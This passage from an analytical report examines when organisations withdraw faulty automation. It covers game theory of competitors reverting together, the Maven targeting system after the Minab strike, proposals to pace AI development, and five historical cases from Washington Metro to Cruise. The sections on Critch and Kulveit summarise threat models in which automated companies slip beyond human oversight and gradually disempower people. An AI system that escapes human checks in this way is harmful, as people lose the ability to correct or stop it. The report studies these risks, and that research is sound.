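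Two cases can't show how long correction usually takes. An organisation that fixes a fault within a month rarely becomes the subject of a public inquiry, so famous scandals make correction look slower than it normally is. But faults that nobody manages to prove don't lead to inquiries either. To prove the fault in their case, the subpostmasters needed hundreds of people willing to sue a much richer organisation, and they needed the records to survive. Clarke's advice about the destroyed minutes came to light only during the criminal appeals, more than seven years after he wrote it.

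An operator could shorten the delay by agreeing in advance not to demand money or accuse anyone in a disputed case until an independent reviewer with full access to the system's logs has examined it. The reviewer should be someone who did not choose the system and does not have to defend its past results. This would have been fairly cheap for the Post Office, because Fujitsu was already recording keystrokes.

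## Why competitors hesitate to step back alone

An organisation that admits a fault and can afford to revert may still keep its system because its rivals are keeping theirs. Suppose two insurers use the same faulty claims software. Keeping it carries an expected loss of 5 for each insurer (again in millions of dollars), while returning to human handlers costs 2. An insurer that reverts also loses business worth 6 if its rival keeps the software, because the rival can settle claims faster and charge less. The table shows what one insurer loses in each case.

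| | Rival keeps the software | Rival reverts |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer keeps the software | 5 | 5 |
| Insurer reverts | 2 + 6 = 8 | 2 |

If each insurer expects the other to keep the software, both keep it and lose 5, although they would each lose only 2 if they reverted together. This can happen even if both companies' directors fully understand the fault and ignore their sunk costs.

An insurer is better off reverting if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to revert too. Reverting costs it $2 + 6(1 - p)$ on average, where $p$ is the probability it gives to the rival reverting, and this is less than 5 whenever $p$ is above one half. Reverting is harder to justify with more rivals. If an insurer has five rivals, any one of which could take the business by keeping the software, and thinks each is independently 80% likely to revert, the chance that all five will is only about 33% ($0.8^5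 \approx 0.33$), so it would keep the software.

Game theorists call this an assurance game, and a believable promise is enough to solve it. An insurer that trusts its rival to revert has no reason to break its own promise, because keeping the software would cost it 5 instead of 2. But if an insurer that keeps its software also wins the 6 in business that its reverting rival loses, it comes out 1 ahead ($6 - 5$). Each insurer then does best if only the other one reverts. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and promises alone won't solve it. A regulator could solve it by imposing a fine of more than 3 on any insurer that keeps the software. Reverting would then be cheaper whatever the rival did.

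### The argument that competition pushes people out

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues apply this reasoning to the whole economy in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They expect AI systems eventually to make better and faster decisions than people about investments, supplies and much else. A company that insisted on strict human oversight would then fall behind companies that gave it up, perhaps too far to compete. Software is also easier to expand than a workforce, because a company can copy it, run it all night and retrain it quickly, while a human expert takes years to train.

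Two of their other points bear on returning work to people. Employers pay taxes on human workers and have to follow labour law, but using AI carries few equivalent costs, so governments add to the disadvantage of employing people. Companies and workers may also stop investing in a skill as soon as they expect AI to replace it, so there could be fewer skilled people to fall back on even before the AI system arrives.

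In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, Critch (2021) tells a story about software that becomes so good at management that managers let it do their jobs. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so companies in nearly every industry adopt it. The most automated companies trade with each other faster than anyone can follow, and they sell people plenty of cheap goods. By the time people are sure that these companies are not serving human interests, they depend on the companies too heavily to stop them.

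Critch then changes the details. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, governments demand detailed reports from the automated companies, but some countries loosen their rules to attract business and their economies boom, so stricter countries follow them or lose influence. Some people ask their governments to bring back human-centred production, and the governments find they could do so only by fighting a civil war. The outcome is the same each time because the competitive pressure is the same, and if one company stepped back, another would take its place.

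This leads Critch to suggest, more hopefully, that changing a whole group's course can be easier than changing one member's. If several friends are walking to a restaurant, someone who wants one of them to skip the meal may do better by persuading everyone to go elsewhere. Similarly, neither of the two insurers will revert alone, but both would accept a joint plan. The countries in Christiano's story could also shut down their automated economies together, but any country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant.

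These arguments are about incentives, and neither paper measures how much of a disadvantage human oversight is. It probably varies a lot. An insurer that has people review only the rejected claims might be slightly slower than its rivals and lose very few customers. Competition also explains why companies would automate, but it explains less well why automation would hurt people. A fully automated company could keep up with its rivals and still spend its profits as its shareholders wished, provided its AI systems did what they were told. The argument therefore also depends on people being unable to check what such systems do. Kulveit and colleagues expect this because they think the work will be too fast, large and complex to oversee.

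### When competition speeds reversal

Competition can also hurt a company that keeps a faulty system. Commonwealth Bank and Klarna both brought people back into customer service, where the poor answers were going to their own customers. Dissatisfied customers can leave, and rivals with better service have good reason to advertise it. Critch acknowledges research showing that companies have sometimes competed to be safer, and accepts that competition is likely to work differently from one industry to another.

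Two things separate these cases from the deadlock: who bears the loss, and whether the faulty system still gives its user an advantage. Let $L$ be the total harm the fault is expected to cause and $s$ the share of it that the operator pays for, through compensation or fines. If $c$ is the cost of reverting and $a$ is the business lost by reverting alone, an operator that cares only about money will revert alone when

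$$sL > c + a$$

In the example, $c$ is 2 and $a$ is 6. The loss of 5 could be a quarter of a total harm of 20, with customers bearing the rest. If a court made the insurer pay for half of the harm, its loss would rise to 10 and it would revert whatever its rival did. It would also revert if $a$ fell to 2, perhaps because customers had grown wary of automated claims and would pay more for a human decision. If they were wary enough to switch insurers, $a$ would be negative and reverting would win business.

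A visible malfunction can help by showing that $L$ is larger than the operator thought, leading a regulator to raise $s$, or frightening customers and so reducing $a$. It is least likely to help if the victims are not customers, have no access to a court and can't vote against the people in charge.

### Maven after the Minab school strike

Victims of military targeting errors are usually in that position. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two American missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

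US forces were using the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. It also identifies the unit best placed to strike each target and suggests how to attack, but people make the final decision.

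The Pentagon had still not released its investigation by 26 November (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*), so most of what is known comes from officials speaking anonymously. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. In 2019 an analyst noted changes at the site, but in a digital tool that was not linked to the military's database for developing targets. Others reviewed the building several more times without correcting the database, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). Officials involved in the investigation also blamed rushed planning, cuts to civilian-protection staff, and too much reliance on AI.

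Staff at US Central Command seem to have relied on Maven to spot old or inconsistent intelligence, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, which draws on a Washington Post report. Nothing reported so far shows that an AI system chose the school by itself, as The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* points out. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former military officials say the compound had probably been on a target list that people had compiled over decades. On this account, more AI might have prevented the strike, because software can compare old and new satellite images or search the internet for a school.

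Palantir denies that its software was at fault. It told the Washington Post that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in the intelligence. In October its chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, called Bloomberg's report that personnel had relied too heavily on Maven "wrong". He said human error was the likely cause, but that people should wait for the final investigation. Asianet Newsable's *PLTR Stock At Record High* reports that Palantir had nonetheless built extra AI agents to double-check targeting work.

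These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Some people may have left the wrong entry in the database, while others trusted Maven to catch mistakes that its maker says it was not responsible for catching. If so, switching Maven off would not have corrected the entry, and planners working by hand from the same database might have chosen the same building. But they would have worked more slowly. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which left very little time to check each one.

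The Pentagon did not withdraw Maven after the strike, and its use grew. On 9 March, nine days later, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg signed a letter making it an official programme with stable long-term funding, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). Officials had probably been planning this before the war, so the letter is weak evidence of how they judged Minab. The later growth is more informative. Maven had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 by September, a Pentagon official told a conference, according to Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026). In August a memo ordered agencies to find uses for Palantir's software, according to Wakeman's *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work* (2026).

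Going back is also becoming harder. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems the military once used to analyse data.

The incentives also favoured keeping Maven. Iranian families bore nearly all of the harm, while the US government faced criticism and questions from Congress. Maven also appeared to save a great deal of labour. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* cites a report that about 20 people using Maven had matched the targeting output of a 2,000-person unit in the Iraq war. Sankar made an even larger claim, that one person could now do in four hours what had taken 50 people two weeks. At 40 hours a week, that is 4 hours of work instead of 4,000. A commander who gave up Maven would need far more staff or have to accept far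 fewer targets.

That advantage may be smaller than it looks, because a longer list of targets does not necessarily help win a war. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory. American forces hit 13,000 targets in 38 days, and by July the head of Central Command had reportedly told the White House that the target list was mostly exhausted, but the war was still going on in November. The United States could probably have spent an extra day checking its fixed targets for schools without much military disadvantage, but the same delay might be much more dangerous against an enemy with similar targeting software.

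So the military could have restricted Maven without giving it up, for instance by requiring someone to look at a recent image of each building before striking it. In *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), Brian Hudson criticises the lack of a rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave harm to civilians.

The Pentagon has moved towards fixing its systems instead of stepping back from them. It announced an initiative on AI agents after the reports about the disconnected databases, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Some targeting experts want software to compare targets with public services such as Google Maps and send anything odd to a person. This would be a good check and might well have flagged the school. But staff who relied on Maven to notice stale data could come to rely on the new software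 in the same way.

Google stepped back from Maven alone. It was the original technology partner when the project began in 2017, but it withdrew the following year after its employees protested. Palantir took over and built the present system. Google could keep its own staff out of the work, but the military still got its software, much as one would expect from Critch's argument.

### Proposals to slow AI developers together

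Companies that build AI models could face a similar choice if one of their systems failed badly. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September, with support from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. In November Amodei, who opposes a general pause, set out possible legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Leading developers would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and let evaluators into their laboratories. The government could block risky training. A developer would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using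 a much stronger model to help build the next one.

A company that follows the waiting period would want its rivals to be bound by the same rule. Suppose a developer is 120 days ahead of its nearest competitor and waits 90 days after each new model, while the competitor never waits. The first wait cuts the lead to 30 days, and the second puts the competitor 60 days ahead. If both wait, the lead stays at 120 days. In either case the developer gets 90 days to look for malfunctions before the model helps to build a successor, but a company that waits alone may not be able to do so more than once.

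David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Regulatory capture means that an industry gets rules that serve its own interests at the public's expense. The concern is reasonable, because if the required tests cost $50 million a year, a giant company could easily afford them but a small competitor might have to close.

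However, self-interest doesn't show that a rule is bad. Both insurers in the example and their customers would gain from an order to revert, so honest companies would ask for one too. The details of the rule are better evidence than the motives of the people proposing it. A rule that required every start-up to pay for the same audits would look much more like capture than one that covered only developers of the most powerful models, which would exempt most small companies. The choice of evaluators would also matter, since a company that picked its own could get an easy test.

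The White House accord of 29 September between President Trump and several AI companies is voluntary. In CBS News' *Transcript* (2026) of an interview with Sankar, the interviewer describes a pledge to set up robust internal controls, work with an external auditor and form a committee to evaluate the auditor's reports. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form safety teams and hire auditors by the end of the month. The White House expects minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027.

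Of these measures, only Amodei's legislation would bind rivals together, and only if it passed. Even then, it would presumably cover only companies within reach of American law, so a Chinese developer could carry on. The open letter is international in scope, but it is not binding, and governments would still have to agree to use the tools it calls for. The accord depends on the companies keeping their word.

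Voluntary promises could still help if the developers are in an assurance game. An auditor that rivals trusted would make each company more confident that the others were keeping to the accord, which would raise $p$. Public support for a slowdown from the heads of competing companies is mildly encouraging for the same reason. But if a company could take a large share of the market by carrying on while the others waited, the accord would need someone to punish cheating as well as an audit to reveal it.

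The accord also concerns the companies that make AI models, but many decisions about taking back control belong to the organisations that use the models. Sankar told CBS News that Palantir was not asked to sign because it does not make models. Even if the six companies kept every promise in the accord, the Pentagon could still continue using Maven without a pause after another strike like the one on Minab.

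## Historical cases in which automation was withdrawn or suspended

Since 2006, Washington's Metro, the Netherlands, the US Navy, the airlines that flew the Boeing 737 MAX and the robotaxi company Cruise have all withdrawn automation, by choice or under orders, after it failed or someone showed that it could. Only Cruise's cars relied on modern AI. Metro and the airlines later brought their automation back. The Dutch and the Navy decided to return to older equipment, and Cruise left the robotaxi business while its rivals continued.

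### Washington Metro

On 22 June 2009 a Metro train ran into the back of a stopped train near Fort Totten station. The crash killed nine people on the moving train, including its driver. A computer had been controlling the train's speed while she monitored it.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, traced the crash to a failure in train detection in *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010). One of Metro's automated systems detected trains through electrical circuits in the track and set a safe speed limit for each one, and a separate system drove the trains within those limits. Five days before the crash, workers had replaced part of a circuit near Fort Totten and turned up its power. From then on, a stray signal made that stretch of track look empty even when a train was on it. Faster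 trains presumably rolled through, but on 22 June a slow train stopped there, and the automation set the speed of the train behind it to 55 mph. According to the Associated Press (2010), the driver braked within three seconds of the stopped train coming into view, but her train slowed only to 44 mph before the collision.

Metro switched to manual driving immediately. It could do this because every train already had a driver on board and a manual setting on the console. The drivers were also in practice, since Metro's ban on manual driving had lasted only from November 1995 to January 1996, when a train in automatic mode failed to stop on icy rails and hit a standing train.

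The fault remained under manual driving. Drivers still got their speed limits from the same protection system, and the NTSB found that the bad circuit missed trains in either mode. A person at the controls might have been more careful, since a passenger remembered the driver announcing another train ahead shortly before the computer accelerated. But the switch to manual driving was mostly a precaution, taken before anyone knew the cause. Engineers addressed the fault more directly when they began checking data from about 3,000 track circuits twice a day for trains that had disappeared from detection.

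Metro had been warned four years earlier, in 2005, when another circuit failed to detect trains near Rosslyn station and trains nearly collided twice. Metro then devised a better test for its circuits, which would have caught the fault at Fort Totten, but none of the technicians the NTSB interviewed had heard of it. Nobody outside Metro was well placed to notice, since even the committee that oversaw its safety could not enter its property without permission.

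Metro always meant to bring automatic driving back. In April 2015, it announced that eight-car trains on the Red Line would return to automatic mode that month and that the other lines would follow in late 2017, according to Mass Transit's *Metro to Return Red Line to ATO Operation* (2015). Greater Greater Washington's *Automatic trains will return to the Red Line* confirms that the Red Line trains did start running automatically. Ten years after the crash, however, trains were running manually again and Metro was in no rush to change that, according to Tuss's *No Timetable to Return to Automated Operation 10 Years After Metro Crash*.

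By 2024 most of Metro's drivers had never used automatic mode, so Metro had to train them before it could try again. In WTOP's *How do Metro trains transition from manual to automatic modes* (2024), a Metro official says the agency had tried to resume automatic operation several times, but that doing so took a great deal of training, testing and equipment. The difficulty of switching, which usually makes automation hard to remove, kept Metro's trains under manual control for 15 years, even though managers wanted the automation back and believed it had not caused the crash.

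Automatic driving returned to the Red Line in December 2024. By then Metro had a much stronger regulator, the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission, which can suspend service, take equipment out of use and issue fines. The commission's *Annual Report on WMSC Operations* (2026) describes a marked increase in trains overrunning station platforms after the return. An overrunning train could hit someone working on the track, and its passengers might not be able to get out safely in an emergency. Metro introduced measures against the overruns on 31 December, and in February the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission (2025) made an unannounced inspection of a drivers' training class to check that the measures were in place.

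Trains' *DC Metrorail blocked from expanded use of ATO system* (2025) reports that in April 2025 the commission stopped Metro from extending automatic driving to other lines because of the overruns. Metro updated the software on some of its trains and checked that drivers were following the rules. The commission then approved the remaining lines one by one, and trains were running automatically across the whole system by June. This was a better response to a minor malfunction than Metro's in 2005, because the regulator made Metro work on the problem before automating more lines, even though nobody had died. It was only partly successful, because overruns rose again when the last three lines switched to automatic driving.

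Drivers have kept some authority too. They take over in bad weather or when trains in both directions share one track, and WTOP reports that a driver who feels uncomfortable may switch to manual. They need permission to return to automatic. This is sensible because a mistaken switch to manual only makes the ride slightly rougher, and the drivers get regular practice.

Metro now plans to remove the drivers. The *Rail Modernization Program Plan* (2025) from WMATA, which runs Metro, estimates that full automation could cut the cost of adding train services by up to 41%, largely because more trains would not need more staff. In April 2026 WMATA's board endorsed the plan for the Red Line and budgeted $913 million to modernise the line, including a new signalling system and platform doors. The work will take until at least 2032 and depends on federal money, according to Washingtonian's *DC's Metro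 Wants to Install Platform Doors and Run Fully Automated Trains*.

The drivers' union considers this premature. It said Metro should first deal with roughly $15 billion of repairs, and it was worried about jobs and passengers' safety (Ryan, 2026, *Metro board to vote on plan to fully automate Red Line*). Metro's general manager, Randy Clarke, replied that automation "doesn't mean less staff" (Fox 5 DC, *WMATA board approves plan aimed at automating trains*). Outside experts who reviewed the programme supported aiming for the highest grade of automation, according to a July update from WMATA (2026).

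The new system may well be safer than the old one, and the platform doors should prevent many deaths. But Metro could not respond to another crash like the one at Fort Totten as it did in 2009. With nobody in the cab, it would have to stop the trains until it found enough drivers. It could keep drivers in reserve, but paying them would use up some of the savings.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX passenger jet has flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. The original version relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the sensor wrongly showed that the nose was too high, MCAS pushed the nose down, and could do so again after the pilots corrected it.

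On 28 October 2018, the crew of a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, helped by an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, switched off the motor that MCAS, an automated flight-control system, was using. They landed safely at their destination. Indonesian investigators found that the crew's report left out important details, and the airline put the aircraft back into service. It crashed the next morning, killing all 189 people on board.

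The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told airlines on 7 November how pilots should respond to this failure. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing revised the software. On 3 December an internal FAA analysis estimated that the fleet would have about 15 fatal crashes over its life if nobody fixed MCAS. The public learned of this estimate a year later, at a hearing of the House of Representatives' transportation committee.

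An estimate of 15 crashes sounds like an obvious reason to ground an aircraft, but the FAA was deciding about the next few months. Assume that the fleet would grow to 4,800 aircraft, each flying for 30 years. Fewer than 400 were in service by March 2019, 97 days after the analysis. The expected number of crashes in that time was

$$\frac{15}{4800 \times 30} \times 400 \times \frac{97}{365} \approx 0.01$$

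or about a 1% chance of one crash. Officials who believed the estimate could therefore think they had time for a repair. It was still a poor gamble, with well over a hundred lives at stake on a typical flight. The estimate was also far too reassuring. It relied on assumptions about how pilots would react, and one accident had already shown that a crew could fail to recover.

On 10 March 2019 a 737 MAX flown by Ethiopian Airlines crashed in similar circumstances, killing 157 people. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March, and the European Union did so on 12 March. The FAA first said it had no basis for a grounding, but ordered one on 13 March, citing satellite data and evidence from the wreckage that linked the two crashes.

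The 737 MAX grounding lasted 20 months in the United States and longer in some other countries. Airlines flew other aircraft and cancelled some flights. This was expensive, but the 737 MAX made up only around 2% of the world's airliners, so air travel did not depend on it.

The FAA let the Boeing 737 MAX fly again in November 2020 with its MCAS software repaired rather than removed. The software now compares two sensors, acts only once each time they show a problem, and can't push the nose down harder than pilots can pull it up, which gives pilots back the final say. Airlines must also train pilots in a simulator. The suspension mattered because it kept passengers off the aircraft while Boeing worked on the fix, whereas they had continued to fly on it between the two crashes.

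### Dutch voting machines

The Netherlands gave up its voting machines without a known malfunction. By 2006 about 90% of Dutch voters used machines made by Nedap, and most of the rest used machines made by Sdu. The machines recorded votes electronically and kept no paper copy for recounts.

That October a campaign group called We Don't Trust Voting Computers demonstrated on national television how to rig a Nedap machine. Someone with about five minutes' access to a machine could replace its memory chips and make it miscount votes without showing any sign of a problem. The group also programmed a machine to play chess, to show that it was an ordinary computer and would run whatever software it was given. A nearby radio receiver could also pick up signals that revealed how someone was voting.

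The Dutch intelligence service tested the machines for the radio problem and found it was worst in the Sdu machines, whose signals it could read from tens of metres away. On 30 October, less than four weeks after the broadcast and just over three weeks before a general election, the responsible minister banned the Sdu machines. Some of the about 35 municipalities that had planned to use them borrowed Nedap machines, and others used paper. The Nedap machines stayed in use with extra security measures.

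The government then set up two commissions. One examined how the country had come to rely on these machines and found that the ministry had too little technical knowledge of its own and depended on the suppliers. The other considered how people should vote in future. It reported on 27 September 2007 that the existing machines were not transparent or verifiable enough, and the government announced the same day that it would withdraw the rules under which it had approved the machines. The second commission had also proposed that a computer print each voter's ballot, but the government rejected this in May 2008, partly because the printers would be hard to shield against eavesdropping. Dutch voters went back to marking paper ballots with a red pencil and still vote this way.

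Of the five cases, this is the best evidence that people can take back a task before anyone gets hurt, but the task was unusually easy to take back. Marking a ballot takes no training, and a municipality needs extra people to count votes for only a night or so every year or two. Paper had never disappeared completely. Slower results were a minor drawback, and the country had no rival that would gain by counting its own votes faster.

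The campaigners also demonstrated the machines' weakness persuasively on television, which gave the public something to react to. Without the demonstration, people might never have seen a malfunction, because a rigged machine would have given a plausible result. AI researchers who publish examples of models misbehaving in tests are trying to do something similar, although a company can more easily respond that it has already released a better model.

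### The Navy's touchscreens

The destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore on 21 August 2017. The collision killed 10 sailors, injured 48 and caused more than $223 million of damage, according to the Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision*. The Navy later decided to replace touchscreen controls with older equipment that people found easier to control. The touchscreens did not make decisions, so the Navy was not taking back delegated control in the usual sense.

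Shortly before the collision, the captain noticed the helmsman struggling to control both steering and speed, and ordered a second sailor to take over the speed controls at a neighbouring station. While transferring the speed controls, the crew accidentally moved the steering there too. The helmsman then thought the steering had failed, according to NTSB findings quoted in Riviera's *Touchscreens pinpointed as the cause of the collision*. When the second sailor tried to slow the ship, the controls for its two propellers were not linked, so one kept turning much faster than the other. Task & Purpose reports that this put the ship on course to hit the tanker.

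The NTSB adopted its full report, *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* (2019), almost two years after the collision. It concluded that the design of the touchscreens made the crew's errors more likely. A sailor can see and feel when the levers of a physical throttle are in different positions. The NTSB's summary, *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight*, gives the probable cause as the Navy's failure to oversee the ship effectively, not the screens. A more manual setting is not always safer. The investigators also criticised the crew for steering in a backup manual mode, because that mode let one station take control from another by accident.

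In August 2019 the Navy announced that it would put physical throttles back on its destroyers, after an internal survey found that crews overwhelmingly preferred them, according to USNI News' *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls* (2019). The work was to begin within 18 to 24 months, so even the first ship might wait until almost four years after the collision. The Navy was partly prepared for the change, because most of its ships still had mechanical throttles and plenty of sailors knew how to use them. But unlike Metro, whose drivers could turn a switch, it had to design, buy and install new equipment on each destroyer.

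### Cruise

On the night of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Many human drivers might also have hit her. Moving the car afterwards was a much clearer failure of the software, which had misjudged the type of collision. Cruise's staff met California's Department of Motor Vehicles the next day. The department later said that they had shown it video of the first impact but not of the dragging, and that it received the full recording ten days after the meeting. Cruise disputed this, but a law firm it hired to investigate found that Cruise's staff had failed to make sure regulators knew about the dragging.

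On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver. Its main reasons were that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. Two days later Cruise stopped driverless operations in the rest of the country. In November it recalled 950 cars to change the software that had made the car pull over. Cruise returned to some public roads in 2024 with human safety drivers, but that December its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business.

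General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business after spending about $10 billion on Cruise, so sunk costs don't always keep companies from abandoning a project. The company expected to save more than $1 billion a year by stopping, and said that expanding the business would take too much time and money in an increasingly competitive market.

Waymo kept its permits and expanded, and by April 2025 was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week across several cities. The suspension was quick and probably made other companies more careful about what they told regulators. But it applied to only one company's cars, and customers who had liked driverless taxis could use another company's.

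### Comparing the five cases

| Case | Trigger | Time to the decision | Who decided | Fallback | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Metro | Collision that killed 9 people | Almost none | Metro | Drivers already on the trains | Automatic driving returned after 15 years |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Two crashes that killed 346 people | 4½ months from the first crash, 3 days from the second | Aviation regulators | Other aircraft | Returned after 20 months with revised software |
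| Dutch voting machines | Public demonstration of weaknesses | 4 weeks for one make, about a year for the other | Dutch government | Paper ballots | Lasting return to paper |
| USS John S. McCain | Collision that killed 10 people | 2 years | US Navy | Throttles still used on other ships | Planned return to physical throttles |
| Cruise | Serious injury to one pedestrian | 22 days | California regulators | Human drivers and other robotaxis | Cruise closed while Waymo expanded |

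In four of the five cases, the decision followed sudden harm, and two of those four can be compared with an earlier warning. Metro had the same kind of fault in 2005 and 2009, with drivers on its trains both times, but it returned to manual operation only after people died. The FAA could have grounded the 737 MAX after the first crash, and airlines had other aircraft they could use. The agency acted only after the second crash, when foreign regulators had already grounded the aircraft and there was more evidence of a common cause. These comparisons are more informative than the count of four out of five because so much else stayed the same. They suggest that near misses, and even one disaster, may lead only to a repair.

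Knowing the cause of a malfunction seems to matter less than one might expect when people decide whether to suspend a system. Metro switched to manual driving before it knew what had gone wrong, and China grounded the 737 MAX within a day of the second crash. Both could act on suspicion because a mistaken halt would have done them fairly little harm. The FAA waited for evidence linking the crashes and was one of the last major regulators to act. Knowing the cause may matter more later, when people decide whether to bring a system back. Boeing could show regulators a specific change to MCAS, but the Dutch government had no comparable way to assure voters that a machine without a paper record had counted correctly.

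In every case somebody had the authority to withdraw or suspend the automation, but authority alone was not enough. Metro's managers could have acted in 2005, the FAA in November 2018, and the Australian government years before it ended Robodebt. Outside authority helped most at Cruise, where the company had a strong financial reason to keep its cars on the road and regulators did not.

All five also had a usable fallback. Nobody had to train a new workforce before reverting, whereas the Canadian government would have had to train one to replace Phoenix with its old pay system. People could use the older equipment the same day if it was still in place. The Navy's destroyers did not have it, so reverting took years even though the Navy was willing and had plenty of money.

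Competition put little pressure on most of these decisions. Metro has no rival underground railway, and nobody competes with the Dutch government to run its elections. Airlines with the 737 MAX lost business to airlines without it, but regulators had grounded the aircraft for everyone, so no airline could gain by continuing to fly it. Cruise was the most exposed to a competitor, and it never resumed its service.

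However, these five cases can't show how often people take back control after a failure, because they were chosen as cases where people did. Suppose 100 organisations have a serious malfunction, 90 of them have a fallback, and five of those 90 revert to it. The other 85 keep their automated systems despite having a fallback. Someone who studied only the five that reverted would find a fallback every time and might conclude that having one almost guarantees reversion. The five historical cases are as compatible with a reversion rate of 5% as with one of 50%.

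A fair estimate of how often malfunctions lead to withdrawal would need a list of malfunctions that someone compiled without knowing how the operators responded. For instance, a researcher could take every serious incident a regulator recorded in a given year and check five years later which systems were still running. The 695 agent incidents Wang and colleagues collected could be a starting point, although news reports favour dramatic failures, which may be the most likely to lead to a system's withdrawal.
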